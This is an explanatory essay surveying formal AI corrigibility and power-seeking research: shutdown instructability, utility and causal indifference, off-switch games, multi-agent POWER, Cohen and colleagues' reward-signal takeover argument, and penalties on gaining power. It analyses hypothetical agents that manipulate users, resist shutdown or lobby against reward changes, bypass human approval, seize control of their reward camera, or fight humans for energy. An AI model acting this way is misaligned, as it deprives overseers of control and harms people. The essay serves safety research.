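Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no incentive to resist, and they thought two simple proposals inadequate. One was to penalise deception. If the agent would still gain from misleading its programmers, it has a reason to look for ways to mislead them that the penalty doesn't cover. They compared adding the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

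The other proposal is to make the agent uncertain about its goal. Suppose an agent aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and the programmers plan to express dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. The agent would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

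Carey and Everitt developed a formal variant of corrigibility for the case of a single request to shut down. Their shutdown problem has five parts, each of which can affect the next:

agent's first decision → human's request → agent's second decision → shutdown → human's utility

The first decision covers everything the agent does before the request, such as shaping a conversation or building other agents. The second is its response to the request. Shutdown is a separate step because an agent that decides to comply may be unable to stop what it has started, and shutdown only counts if any agents it has built stop too. A policy is beneficial if the human's expected utility is at least 0, the neutral level.

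Write U for the human's utility and U_off for what it would be if the agent shut down. A policy is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1.
- Vigilance: with probability 1, the human requests shutdown whenever E[U | what the human knows] < E[U_off | what the human knows].
- Caution: E[U_off] ≥ 0.

Writing do(request) means we insert the request into the model, even in situations where the human would not have made it. Obedience therefore covers unexpected requests. A weaker definition of obedience covers only requests that actually occur, so an agent that never receives one satisfies it automatically.

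Obedience rules out a chatbot that opens a new window after the user tells it to stop. But an obedient chatbot could still hide what it is doing so that the user never has a reason to object, and the vigilance condition rules this out.

An agent that meets both conditions can still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. For example, an agent might run a town's water supply and have dismantled the old control system. If the town's utility is −5 when the agent continues and −10 when it stops, a vigilant official would not request shutdown. The caution condition excludes this agent because shutting it down gives the town a utility below 0.

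Vigilance, obedience and caution together guarantee that a policy is beneficial. When shutdown would be better, a vigilant human requests it and an obedient agent complies, so the human gets the value of shutdown. In all other cases, the policy is at least as good as shutdown. The human therefore does at least as well on average as under shutdown, which has an average value of at least 0 by the caution condition.

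The definition covers Soares and colleagues' criteria as they apply to shutdown, except that it only partly forbids manipulation. In Carey and Everitt's example, an agent cures cancer while manipulating a person into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person might not shut it down, because the good outweighs the harm.

Shutdown instructability concerns what the agent does, while Soares and colleagues' criteria partly concern what it attempts. Carey and Everitt consider behaviour easier to test, since a tester doesn't need access to the agent's internals. But the result also depends on the human, so a policy could be shutdown instructable with an attentive engineer but not with a distracted one.

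### Two chatbots with the same score

In Carey and Everitt's model of the chatbot whose goal is to keep people talking, the user is equally likely to value the conversation or dislike it. Continuing is worth 1 to a user who values it and −1 to one who dislikes it, and shutdown is worth 0 to both. Users normally request what they want, but a manipulated user requests the opposite.

| Policy | User's attitude | User's request | What the agent does | User's utility |
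|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | values it | continue | continues | 1 |
| Respect and obey | dislikes it | shut down | shuts down | 0 |
| Manipulate and invert | values it | shut down | continues | 1 |
| Manipulate and invert | dislikes it | continue | shuts down | 0 |

Both policies have an expected utility of 1/2. Both are also shutdown aligned, meaning the agent shuts down whenever shutdown would be better for the human, given what the human knows, whether or not anyone requests it. This property is useful where constant supervision is impractical. Any shutdown-instructable policy is also shutdown aligned, but not every shutdown-aligned policy is instructable. For example, the chatbot that manipulates and inverts continues when a user tells it to stop.

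Only the obedience condition fails here. The vigilance condition is met despite the manipulation, because when a manipulated user dislikes the conversation but fails to request shutdown, the agent shuts down anyway and the request is not needed.

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-aligned policy must be at least weakly instructable if the agent is cautious, controls its own shutdown, and doesn't shut down every time. The agent also has to be uncertain enough about the human's values that it can't rule out that shutdown is better when the human has requested it or has not been vigilant. Such an agent can't reliably choose the right moment to stop unless it gets an informed request and follows it.

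The manipulative chatbot avoids this result because it knows exactly how it distorted the request, so it can work out what the user wants. The better an agent can infer people's wishes, the less it needs their instructions to remain shutdown aligned.

### When the human's wishes change

Turner suggested in 2020 that people want corrigible agents because such agents would not obstruct them if they changed their minds. Carey and Everitt define this property, non-obstruction, for a list of possible changes. Each change replaces the human's utility function and the way the human makes requests, but leaves the agent's policy unchanged. The policy is non-obstructive if E[U] ≥ E[U_off] after every change on the list.

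The chatbot that manipulates and inverts fails this test if users come to care only about being obeyed. With a payoff of 1 for obedience and −1 for disobedience, they always get −1. Always shutting down would give them 0 on average, because half of them request it. The chatbot also fails if users learn to see through the manipulation and ask for what they want. It then shuts down for users who value the conversation and continues for those who dislike it, so their average payoff is −1/2. The chatbot that respects and obeys gives users an average of 1 after the first change and 1/2 after the second.

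Carey and Everitt's main theorem is that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for all changes that preserve vigilance. A change preserves vigilance if the human remains vigilant in every situation where they were vigilant before. Without this restriction, an agent could fail the test merely because the human stopped paying attention.

Obedience and vigilance are enough because both still hold after the change. We assume vigilance, and obedience holds because it concerns what happens once we put the request into the model by hand, which doesn't depend on the human's reasons for making the request. The earlier argument then shows that the human does at least as well as under shutdown.

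For the other direction, we look for a change that makes a defective policy worse than shutdown. If the agent might disobey in some situation, we consider a human who requests shutdown in that situation and suffers a huge loss if the agent continues. If the agent doesn't ensure vigilance, we keep the human's behaviour the same and add a huge loss in cases where the human should have requested shutdown and the agent continued.

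Suppose an agent disobeys 1% of the time and is worth 10 to the human otherwise, while shutdown is worth 0. If disobedience is worth −1,000 to the human, the expected utility is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1, which is worse than shutdown. If disobedience is worth −100 at worst, the expected utility is at least 8.9. An agent that rarely disobeys might therefore be acceptable if someone can show that the possible harm is limited, but the theorem gives no guarantee without such a limit.

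Non-obstruction does not require caution, because it only compares leaving the agent on with shutting it down. The agent that runs the water supply meets the condition because leaving it on scores −5 and shutting it down scores −10, although the town would have been better off if nobody had ever installed it.

### Why the definition needs the human's true utility

Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises a reward function subject to obedience, vigilance and caution constraints. If any policy meets all three, the algorithm outputs a shutdown-instructable one. But the vigilance and caution constraints contain the human's true utility function. Designers who knew that function could build an agent to maximise it and would have much less need for instructions. A corrigible agent is also supposed to protect people from errors in the utility function they give it.

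The definition is therefore more useful as a target for methods that only approximate it. Designers could help people stay vigilant by having AI advisers debate a plan, or by training the agent to explain the plan's consequences. They could promote caution by favouring actions with small or reversible effects, which doesn't require knowing exactly what people value. Carey and Everitt expect some of these methods to fall short, since vigilance with probability 1 is a strict requirement.

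Obedience doesn't depend on the human's values, but it requires a definition of shutdown. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that receives a shutdown signal while constructing a building. It may endanger people nearby if it stops controlling its heavy machinery at once, but if it first takes down what it has built, parts of the agent must stay active for hours or days.

### Making the agent indifferent to the request

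Designers can instead choose the agent's payoffs so that it has no reason to influence whether it is asked to shut down. In the simplest version, the agent receives its ordinary utility if nobody presses the shutdown button and a fixed payoff c for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose ordinary operation is worth 10 and the chance of a press is 50%. By giving up 1 unit of ordinary utility, the agent can lower this chance to 10% or raise it to 90%.

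| Agent's choice | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c = 5 + 0.5c |
| Make a press less likely | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c = 8.1 + 0.1c |
| Make a press more likely | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c = 0.9 + 0.9c |

If c is below 7.75, the agent tries to prevent a press. If c is above 10.25, it tries to cause one, perhaps by doing harm until the programmers intervene. The less the agent loses by interfering, the closer c must be to 10 for it not to interfere.

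Utility indifference, a method that Stuart Armstrong proposed, adjusts the payoff automatically. After a first action a and a press of the button, the agent receives

shutdown utility + E[ordinary utility | no press, a] − E[shutdown utility | press, a].

On average, the first and last terms cancel, so the agent expects to earn exactly as much with a press as without one. Once somebody has pressed the button, only the shutdown utility depends on what the agent does next, so the agent shuts down. Before that, it won't give anything up to influence the button. Interference that uses up 1 unit would leave it with 9 whether or not the button is pressed, compared with 10 if it left the button alone.

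*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) applies the same idea to an MDP in which people can replace the agent's reward function through an input terminal. In its example, an agent runs a factory that can make ten cars per step, and it receives a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. People later decide to change the reward for petrol cars to −2. The agent can delay their decision by making nine petrol cars in a step and using the remaining resources for lobbying.

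The agent earns a reward of 20 for each step of petrol cars and 10 for each step of electric cars. If each lobbying step delays the change by one step, the agent loses 2 and gains 10 by lobbying. Holtman's method compensates the agent for the value it loses when the change happens. With ten steps left and no discounting, the change reduces its best total from 200 to 100, so it receives 100 and has no reason to lobby. In Holtman's simulations, the ordinary agent lobbied and the compensated agent never did.

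Holtman proves that, if the terminal works as specified, the compensated agent always acts as if its current reward function will never change. Human control protects people's ability to decide, even when they decide badly. For example, the agent won't interfere if people later change their minds and go back to petrol cars, despite the damage to the climate.

### Where indifference fails

Utility indifference makes an agent act as if nobody will press the shutdown button, so the agent has no reason to prepare for a press. Suppose an agent is writing software for construction machinery. A fast version is worth 10 but ignores shutdown commands, and a slower version is worth 9.99 and obeys them. The shutdown utility is −1,000 if the machinery keeps running after a press and 0 if it stops. Utility indifference adds compensation that cancels this penalty, so the fast version is worth −1,000 +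 10 + 1,000 = 10 after a press, and the agent chooses it. Arbital's online reference article *Utility indifference* lists, as one of the method's aims, that the agent should want to preserve its switch, but the formula does not achieve this.

The method can also make the agent arrange for its own shutdown button to be pressed. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent will get 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It can watch the toss or build an arm that presses the button on tails. If it watches, it expects 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so E[ordinary utility | no press] is 10, and the agent expects 10 whether or not the button is pressed. It therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. Thornley found the same fault, "managing the news", in his own proposal.

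Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, avoids both problems. In Carey and Everitt's version, the agent maximises

E[ordinary utility | do(no request)] + E[shutdown utility | do(request)].

The agent considers a world with the request and a world without it, and ignores its own influence on which one will occur. The fast software now scores 10 − 1,000 = −990 and the slower version 9.99 + 0 = 9.99, so the agent chooses software that obeys. The agent also now expects 5 from the toss with or without the arm, because setting the button to "unpressed" by hand gives it no information about the coin.

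However, both methods only remove the agent's incentive to influence the request, and an agent may still influence it as a side effect. Carey and Everitt give a model in which manipulating an operator brings the agent a separate reward and sometimes stops the operator from requesting a shutdown they want. Both kinds of indifferent agent choose manipulation, and the operator's expected utility is −1/4, which is lower than under shutdown. Neither kind has an incentive to keep the operator informed.

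### Learning what the human wants

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the agent tries to maximise the human's utility. It does not know the utility function at the start, so it learns about it from the human's actions. This gives the agent a reason to pay attention to instructions, but only as evidence about what the human wants.

Carey and Everitt show how an agent can harm its operator if it misinterprets the operator's reports. In their example, the operator wants one of three tasks. The agent believes that, if it manipulates the operator, the operator will name the next task on the list instead of the one they want. It expects a small benefit from manipulation, so it manipulates the operator and corrects for the expected shift. If the operator's reports are always accurate, this correction makes the agent do the wrong task every time. The operator's expected utility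 is then −2/3, compared with 2/3 from an agent that does not manipulate and does as the operator asks.

The table shows what Carey and Everitt prove about each method. For the two indifference methods, the results also require a large enough penalty for continuing after a request.

| Method | Response to a request | Vigilance and caution |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Obeys requests that actually occur, if its first decision always leaves it able to obey and each instruction is always possible | Assumed |
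| Causal indifference | Obeys any request, if some obedient policy exists | Assumed |
| CIRL | Shuts down when needed, if it knows the human's values and observations, controls its own shutdown, and the human never requests shutdown needlessly | Not guaranteed |

None of the three solves the problem of vigilance. The results for the indifference methods assume that if an agent doesn't try to influence the human's request, the human will still be able to make the right request. This seems plausible for a simple machine with a visible fault, but much less so for a system whose plans people cannot follow.

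### The off-switch game

The off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a simple model of how uncertainty about a person's wishes can lead an agent to accept shutdown. The agent can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether to allow the action. The agent and the human receive the same payoff, but only the human knows what the action is worth.

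Suppose the agent thinks that the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. Its choices have these expected payoffs:

- Act: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8.
- Switch off: 0.
- Wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because a rational human allows the action only if it is worth 10.

The agent does best to wait, and would still wait if asking reduced its reward by up to 3.2. This resembles Thorstad's point that an agent may stop when told to because the request gives it information.

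If the human makes mistakes, the agent has less reason to wait. Let e be the probability that the human gives the wrong answer, whatever the action is worth. Waiting is then worth 6(1 − e) − 3.2e = 6 − 9.2e, so the agent acts without permission if e is above about 35%. If the agent is 95% sure that the action is worth 10, acting is worth 9.1 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 9.9e, so it acts without permission if e is above about 4%. If the agent is wrong to be so confident, the human loses the chance to correct it when a correction would be most useful.

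*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves related results for an agent that learns the human's utility function from examples of the human's preferences. If the human is rational, the agent stays under supervision. If the human is rational only within limits, the agent must represent its uncertainty about the utility function rather than rely on a single best estimate.

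In the same example, an agent that reduces its beliefs to an estimate of 2.8 sees no risk that the action is harmful. If the human errs 10% of the time, this agent values waiting at 0.9 × 2.8 = 2.52, which is less than 2.8, so it acts. An agent that keeps track of both possibilities values waiting at 6 − 0.92 = 5.08, so it waits.

Benavoli and colleagues also argue that common methods of collecting preferences can make people look less rational than they are. Someone forced to choose between two answers they cannot compare may choose differently on another day. The agent treats this inconsistency as error, so it has less reason to defer. They therefore propose letting people report that they cannot compare the options. This requires the same kind of gaps in preferences that Thornley uses for a different purpose.

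### When the agent has private information

The human in the off-switch game knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The agent and the human still share a payoff, and the human is rational, but each may know something the other does not.

In their main example, a person wants to delete some files with the agent's help. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows whether the code for the job is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code gives 0, and running it gives:

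| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always waits, the person refuses on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is 2. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal pair of policies. An optimal agent thus bypasses the person half the time, although they want the same thing and the person makes no mistakes.

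In Carey and Everitt's terms, this agent isn't obedient, because an instruction to stop would have no effect when the code is of the legacy type. Its policy is beneficial with the payoffs above but can obstruct the person if those payoffs change. Suppose that legacy code on version 2.0 gives the person a payoff of −100 and the agent's policy stays the same. The expected payoff becomes (3 − 100 + 0 + 5)/4 = −23, while shutdown would give 0. The person would refuse to run the legacy code but has no opportunity to do so.

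Two cases are simple. If the agent knows nothing relevant beyond what the human knows, always waiting is optimal. If the human knows nothing relevant beyond what the agent knows, never waiting is optimal. It seems natural to expect that an agent between these extremes would wait more often if the human knew more, but Garber and colleagues found counterexamples. In one, there are three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code:

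| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the optimal agent always waits. The person agrees only on version 2.0, for an expected payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1. If the person sees the whole number, the optimal agent runs type A without asking and waits for the person's decision on type B. The person allows type B on versions 1.1 and 2.0, and the expected payoff rises to (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 1.33. Always waiting would give 7/6, or 1.17. The new information is more useful if the agent asks only about type B, because the person can then infer the type of code from being asked.

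Making the agent less informed can lead it to wait less. If the human ignores what the agent's question implies, giving the human more information can lower the expected payoff, so an agent could gain by keeping the human less informed.

Communication has similar effects. If the agent can report everything it has observed, always waiting is optimal again. In the main example, the person would then allow only the two profitable combinations, for an expected payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. The shared payoff would also be 2 if the person told the agent the version number and left the decision to the agent, so designers who only want to maximise that payoff have no reason to prefer human control. If the agent can send only a limited set of messages, adding one more can change its optimal policy from always waiting to almost never waiting.

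### Giving the shutdown instruction priority

Designers who want the human to have the final say could give the human's instruction priority over the shared payoff. Benavoli and colleagues first consider an ordinary utility function that adds the value of following a shutdown instruction to the value of the task. If compliance is worth 100, for example, the agent will ignore the instruction when continuing would add 101 to the value of its task, and increasing the value of compliance only raises that threshold.

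One proposal is a lexicographic utility function, which compares options on compliance first and considers the task only to break ties. An agent told to shut down would then never trade compliance for any amount of task value. When told to continue, the agent complies by staying on, so it has no general preference for shutdown and can still be useful.

If an agent gives absolute priority to its chance of complying with future instructions, any increase in that chance, however small, outweighs the entire task. Soares and colleagues warned in 2015 that an agent required to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" might use valuable resources to check repeatedly that it could shut down.

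Giving compliance priority over the task doesn't by itself protect the human from manipulation. Suppose an agent can influence which instruction it receives and gets full credit for following either one. Both instructions then score equally on compliance, so the agent prefers the one that lets it do better at the task. If it would achieve more by staying on, it has a reason to make the human say "continue".

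## When does one agent's control reduce another's?

An agent that gets a person to say "continue" gains control at that person's expense. Other gains in control benefit everyone, as when a robot clears a blocked road that people also use. The theorems about POWER (how well an agent could do, averaged over many goals) concern only one agent's options, so they do not distinguish between these cases. Showing that an agent will disempower people also requires showing how its options are connected to theirs.

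### Two ways to gain two rooms

Suppose an agent can use two rooms in a building and a person can use three others. Each can move to any of their own rooms in one step and stay there. Two more rooms are empty and locked. The agent can gain two rooms by unlocking the empty ones for everybody, or by taking over two of the person's rooms and locking the person out.

| | Agent's rooms | Agent's POWER | Person's rooms | Person's POWER |
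|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 2 | 0.67 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Agent unlocks the empty rooms | 4 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.83 |
| Agent takes two of the person's rooms | 4 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.50 |

Each room's reward is random and uniform between 0 and 1, so the best of k rooms gives k/(k + 1) on average. Empowerment gives the same comparison. The agent's empowerment over its own location rises from 1 bit to 2 bits in both cases, while the person's rises from 1.58 bits to 2.32 bits in one case and falls to 0 in the other.

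A model that contains only the agent's location represents taking rooms and unlocking them in the same way. After either change, the best of the four rooms is a new one for half of the random reward functions, so the agent gains under those and neither gains nor loses under the rest. The agent therefore has no reason in this model to prefer one change to the other.

In his thesis, Turner fills this gap with the premise that agents with badly specified objectives will take resources from people because "there are only so many resources to go around". This premise is plausible for land and energy, but less so for knowledge, which one party can gain without another losing it.

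Total power can change even when total resources are fixed. In the last row, two rooms pass from the person to the agent, but the agent gains only 0.13 of POWER while the person loses 0.25, because losing options matters more to someone who has few.

### When total power is fixed

Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), worked with Turner to extend POWER to several players. In an MDP, what an agent can achieve depends on its state. In a group, it also depends on what the others do. Stavrianos gives the example of a team project, where you could achieve the most if your teammates did whatever you asked and the least if they sabotaged you. His definition therefore takes the other players' strategies as given:

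POWER of a player = E[ highest expected reward the player can get, given the others' strategies ].

E is the average over the player's possible goals. Turner first thought of power as the ability to enforce one's will against everyone else's best efforts, which would cover only the case of sabotage.

The main theorem concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number. For example, suppose an agent and a person each choose the left or the right door. The agent earns 1 if they choose the same door, and the person earns 1 if they don't.

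| Agent's strategy | Person's strategy | Agent's POWER | Person's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | Always left | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Coin toss | Always left | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Coin toss | Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Stavrianos proves that total POWER is never below the constant that the players' rewards add up to, which is 1 here, and equals it exactly when the players are in a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. The best reward each player could get is at least what their present strategy earns, and these earnings add up to the constant. Total POWER is therefore higher than the constant unless every player is already doing as well as possible against the others.

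An agent can reduce a person's power without gaining any itself. In the second row, the agent halves the person's POWER by becoming unpredictable, while its own stays at 1. Stavrianos expects power to become scarcer as agents improve, because they stop making mistakes that others could exploit.

In a comment on the post, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that total power should not be higher when everyone plays badly. Turner replied that the result describes something real and that intuitions about power are wrong here. The total is hard to interpret because it adds up opportunities that the players cannot all use. In the first row, either player could be sure of earning 1, given the other's strategy, but they can never both earn 1 in the same round. A person's own power is more informative than the total for a claim that they have been disempowered.

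The theorem does not cover the agent that unlocks empty rooms, because its situation is not a constant-sum game. Stavrianos conjectures that one player's gain in power tends to reduce another's in other games too, but has not proved it. *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, a follow-up, treats constant-sum games as one extreme and games in which all players receive the same payoff as the other. Most dealings between people and AI systems presumably fall between the two, where Stavrianos's conjecture is still a hypothesis.

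The definition also leaves out the advantage of committing first. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel can force the other to swerve. Turner mentions this kind of power but sets it aside, because the definition takes strategies as given and does not cover how one player's commitment changes another's strategy.

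### Competition over a reward signal

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would compete with people for energy, whatever task its designers intended. Their argument concerns an agent that learns what produces its reward and plans over the long term to get more of it. They do not average over possible goals.

Cohen and Hutter's summary in The Conversation starts with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the display, and the agent's reward is the number the camera records. The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways: they matched the number on the box, or they matched the number in front of the camera. To find out which is right, it can hold a piece of paper showing a different number between the box and the camera. If the box shows 0.6, the paper shows 1 and the agent receives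 a reward of 1, the first explanation is false. From then on, the agent tries to control what the camera records.

The full argument has six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong initial bias against the hypothesis that reward comes from the physical signal.
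4. An experiment to separate the two hypotheses is possible and sacrifices little reward.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions lead to an agent that wants to control its reward signal, and the last two imply that it succeeds against human opposition. The agent could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people. Cohen and Hutter conclude that it would leave no energy for people to survive on. This provides the connection missing from the POWER theorems, because the agent has unlimited demand for a limited supply of energy.

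### Would the agent value its reward?

Turner disputes the idea that a trained agent aims at reward. In a warning he later added to his own copy of Stavrianos's post, he calls it a misconception that reward functions specify goals. In his view, reward is a signal that changes an agent during training, and the agent may end up caring about something else. One critic of Cohen's argument compared the agent to a monk who realises that narcotics would feel more rewarding than meditation, but who may still decline them because he knows they would change what he cares about.

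Cohen replies that some tasks can only be done well by an agent that deliberately pursues reward. For example, to do well at a series of unfamiliar video games, each played fifty times, an agent has to work out what produces reward in each game and then do that. Cohen thinks an agent that had learned this strategy would find that it works elsewhere too. He adds that the agent's deeper reasons for pursuing reward do not affect the argument.

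The video-game example shows that a capable agent must be able to pursue reward, but not that it would do so at the expense of everything else it has learned to value. An agent that likes winning games might study the score closely without wanting to tamper with the display. Even if Turner is right, the agent may not be safe. Quintin Pope, who shares his view, has suggested that an agent might seize control of its reward button to prevent people from changing its values. That would be ordinary power-seeking, and the claim that an agent would do it needs a separate argument.

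Cohen accepts that some agents don't meet the assumptions. An agent that has only seen chessboards might never consider that its reward comes from a computer. One that plans only a few steps ahead would lose too much by experimenting, and one that has stopped learning would have no use for the result. Confining an agent and its operator to a sealed room for each session might prevent the agent from taking control of its reward. But he expects developers to want agents that keep learning and plan far ahead in the real world, unless the law stops them.

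### Would the agent fight, and would it win?

Cohen treats the sixth assumption as close to a definition. By "dangerously advanced" he means capable of taking over the world, and he does not claim that human-level AI could do this. His conclusion therefore applies only if somebody builds an agent that capable.

Whether a conflict is worthwhile depends on how much it would improve the agent's prospects, as with disabling a shutdown switch. Suppose the camera already shows 1 at every step, and people pose a small risk p per step of destroying it for good. With a discount rate of γ, the value of leaving people alone is 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)). Suppose that defeating them would remove the risk entirely, and that losing would leave the agent with nothing.

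| γ | Risk from people per step | Value of leaving them alone | Value after a certain victory | Highest chance of defeat the agent would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 in 1,000 | 91.0 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 0.9999 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 9,901 | 10,000 | 1% |

If people are a negligible threat, the agent would fight them only if it were nearly certain to win. But an agent powerful enough to make people harmless might also be nearly certain to win, so the two conditions are not independent. Its opponents might also include other AI systems, and Tarsney thought the usefulness of power may predict little in that situation.

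### Penalising changes in the agent's own power

Designers could instead discourage an agent from gaining power in the first place. Turner developed attainable utility preservation (AUP) for agents whose reward function may contain mistakes. It penalises an agent for changing its ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals. In simplified form, the agent maximises

task reward − λ × average of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(do nothing)|.

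Qᵢ is the best value the agent could attain on auxiliary goal i after an action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Breaking expensive machinery changes how well the agent could do at many goals, so the agent is penalised for it even if the designers never mentioned machinery. Turner hopes that if an agent can still pursue random goals, it can also pursue the right one once its designers have corrected the reward function.

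Turner reports that AUP led to cautious but effective behaviour in gridworlds, even with randomly generated auxiliary goals. AUP also worked in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells live and die by simple rules, without making agents worse at their tasks. He does not claim that AUP reliably prevents agents from seeking power.

Suppose the auxiliary goals in the building are random rewards for the agent's location, measured per step. Taking two of the person's rooms raises the agent's average attainable reward by 0.13, so at λ = 1 the agent refrains unless taking them increases its task reward by more than that. The penalty also discourages the agent from unlocking the empty rooms, although doing so would benefit the person. If the agent locks the person out of two rooms without using them itself, the penalty is 0 because the agent's own options stay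 the same, but the person's POWER falls from 0.75 to 0.50. The penalty would reflect this loss only if some auxiliary goal depended on where the person could go.

Cohen raises a different objection, which applies to very capable agents. Chance events might change the agent's abilities, so it could reduce its expected penalty by building a helper to keep those abilities constant. The helper could take over the world on the agent's behalf while the agent's measured power hardly changed. The experiments don't test this objection because an agent in a small gridworld has no means of building a helper.

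### Rewarding the agent for a person's power

A more direct approach is to reward an assistant for increasing a person's effective empowerment, which is the information that their actions actually carry about later states. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier systems of this kind by Yuqing Du and colleagues and by Vivek Myers and colleagues. Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues used a simpler version that counts the choices open to the other agent. These assistants do not need to know what the person wants. In the building, such an assistant would unlock the empty rooms and not take the person's own.

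Helping one person can harm another. Yang and colleagues model an assistant that serves a user in the presence of a bystander. They add up the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode, discounting later steps. The assistant disempowers the bystander if this total is lower than it would be with a reference assistant.

Their theorem concerns actions that increase the user's long-run empowerment and reduce the bystander's. Suppose the assistant takes such actions four more times than the reference assistant does, after discounting, and each one reduces the bystander's total by at least 0.2 bits. The bystander then loses at least 0.8 bits. If everything else the assistant does differently adds at most 0.5 bits, the bystander ends up worse off. This is little more than arithmetic, since the limit on the gains is an assumption, but it identifies what one would have to measure.

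Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts of a 5 × 5 gridworld with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal, which reappears elsewhere when they reach it. The researchers trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to help the user reach their goal, and used an assistant that acts randomly as the baseline. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment, with 100 layouts in each row.

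| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, or freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The rates differed significantly between the two objectives only in the last two rows, where the assistant is most capable. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant trained on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference, so it freezes the bystander. The other assistant calculates the user's empowerment as if the bystander moved at random, so it expects some interference. More capable assistants did not always do more harm, perhaps because an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user without obstructing the bystander.

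In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box in place because freeing the bystander never helped the user. The second case counts as disempowerment only because the assistant is compared with one that acts at random, which would sometimes move the box. Compared with having no assistant, the bystander lost nothing, because it would have been trapped anyway.

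The percentages don't estimate how often real assistants harm bystanders, because the program that generated the layouts boxed the user in at the start and kept the other boxes off the bystander's path. The definition also counts any loss, however small, so an assistant with only slight, random effects on the bystander could score around 50%. The 43% and 49% results are therefore weak evidence of harm, but such random effects would not explain the 96% result.

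The measurements also cover less than the definition does. To estimate empowerment, the researchers fix the bystander's first move, let everyone move at random for two more steps, and calculate how much the first move reveals about the bystander's final position. The result reflects where the assistant has put the boxes, but not how it would respond to what the bystander does next.

Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment, in 110 layouts where each person had to collect a key before reaching a goal. The original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user's reward fell significantly. The sum weights both people equally, but other weights are possible, and somebody has to decide how much a user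 should give up for a bystander. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each of them can do.

### Losing power without a ruler

The frozen bystander and the one behind the box both lose power, but only the first is subject to direct interference. The philosopher Adam Bales drew a related distinction in 2024. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, summarise his three ways in which AI could disempower people:

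- Domination: AI systems actively exercise power over people.
- Incapacitation: AI systems undermine people's power to get what they want.
- Disenfranchisement: AI systems play the main part in deciding humanity's future.

An assistant that repeatedly freezes a bystander comes closest to domination. One that blocks the bystander's goal incapacitates them without giving them orders or taking an interest in them.

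Agents can disenfranchise others without interfering with them or obstructing them. Suppose three people settle a town's affairs by majority vote, and the town then gives votes to four AI systems that always agree. The systems have four of the seven votes, so they decide every question. The people's joint empowerment over each yes-or-no decision falls from 1 bit to 0, although they still have their votes, nobody has stopped them from living as they like, and the systems may choose well.

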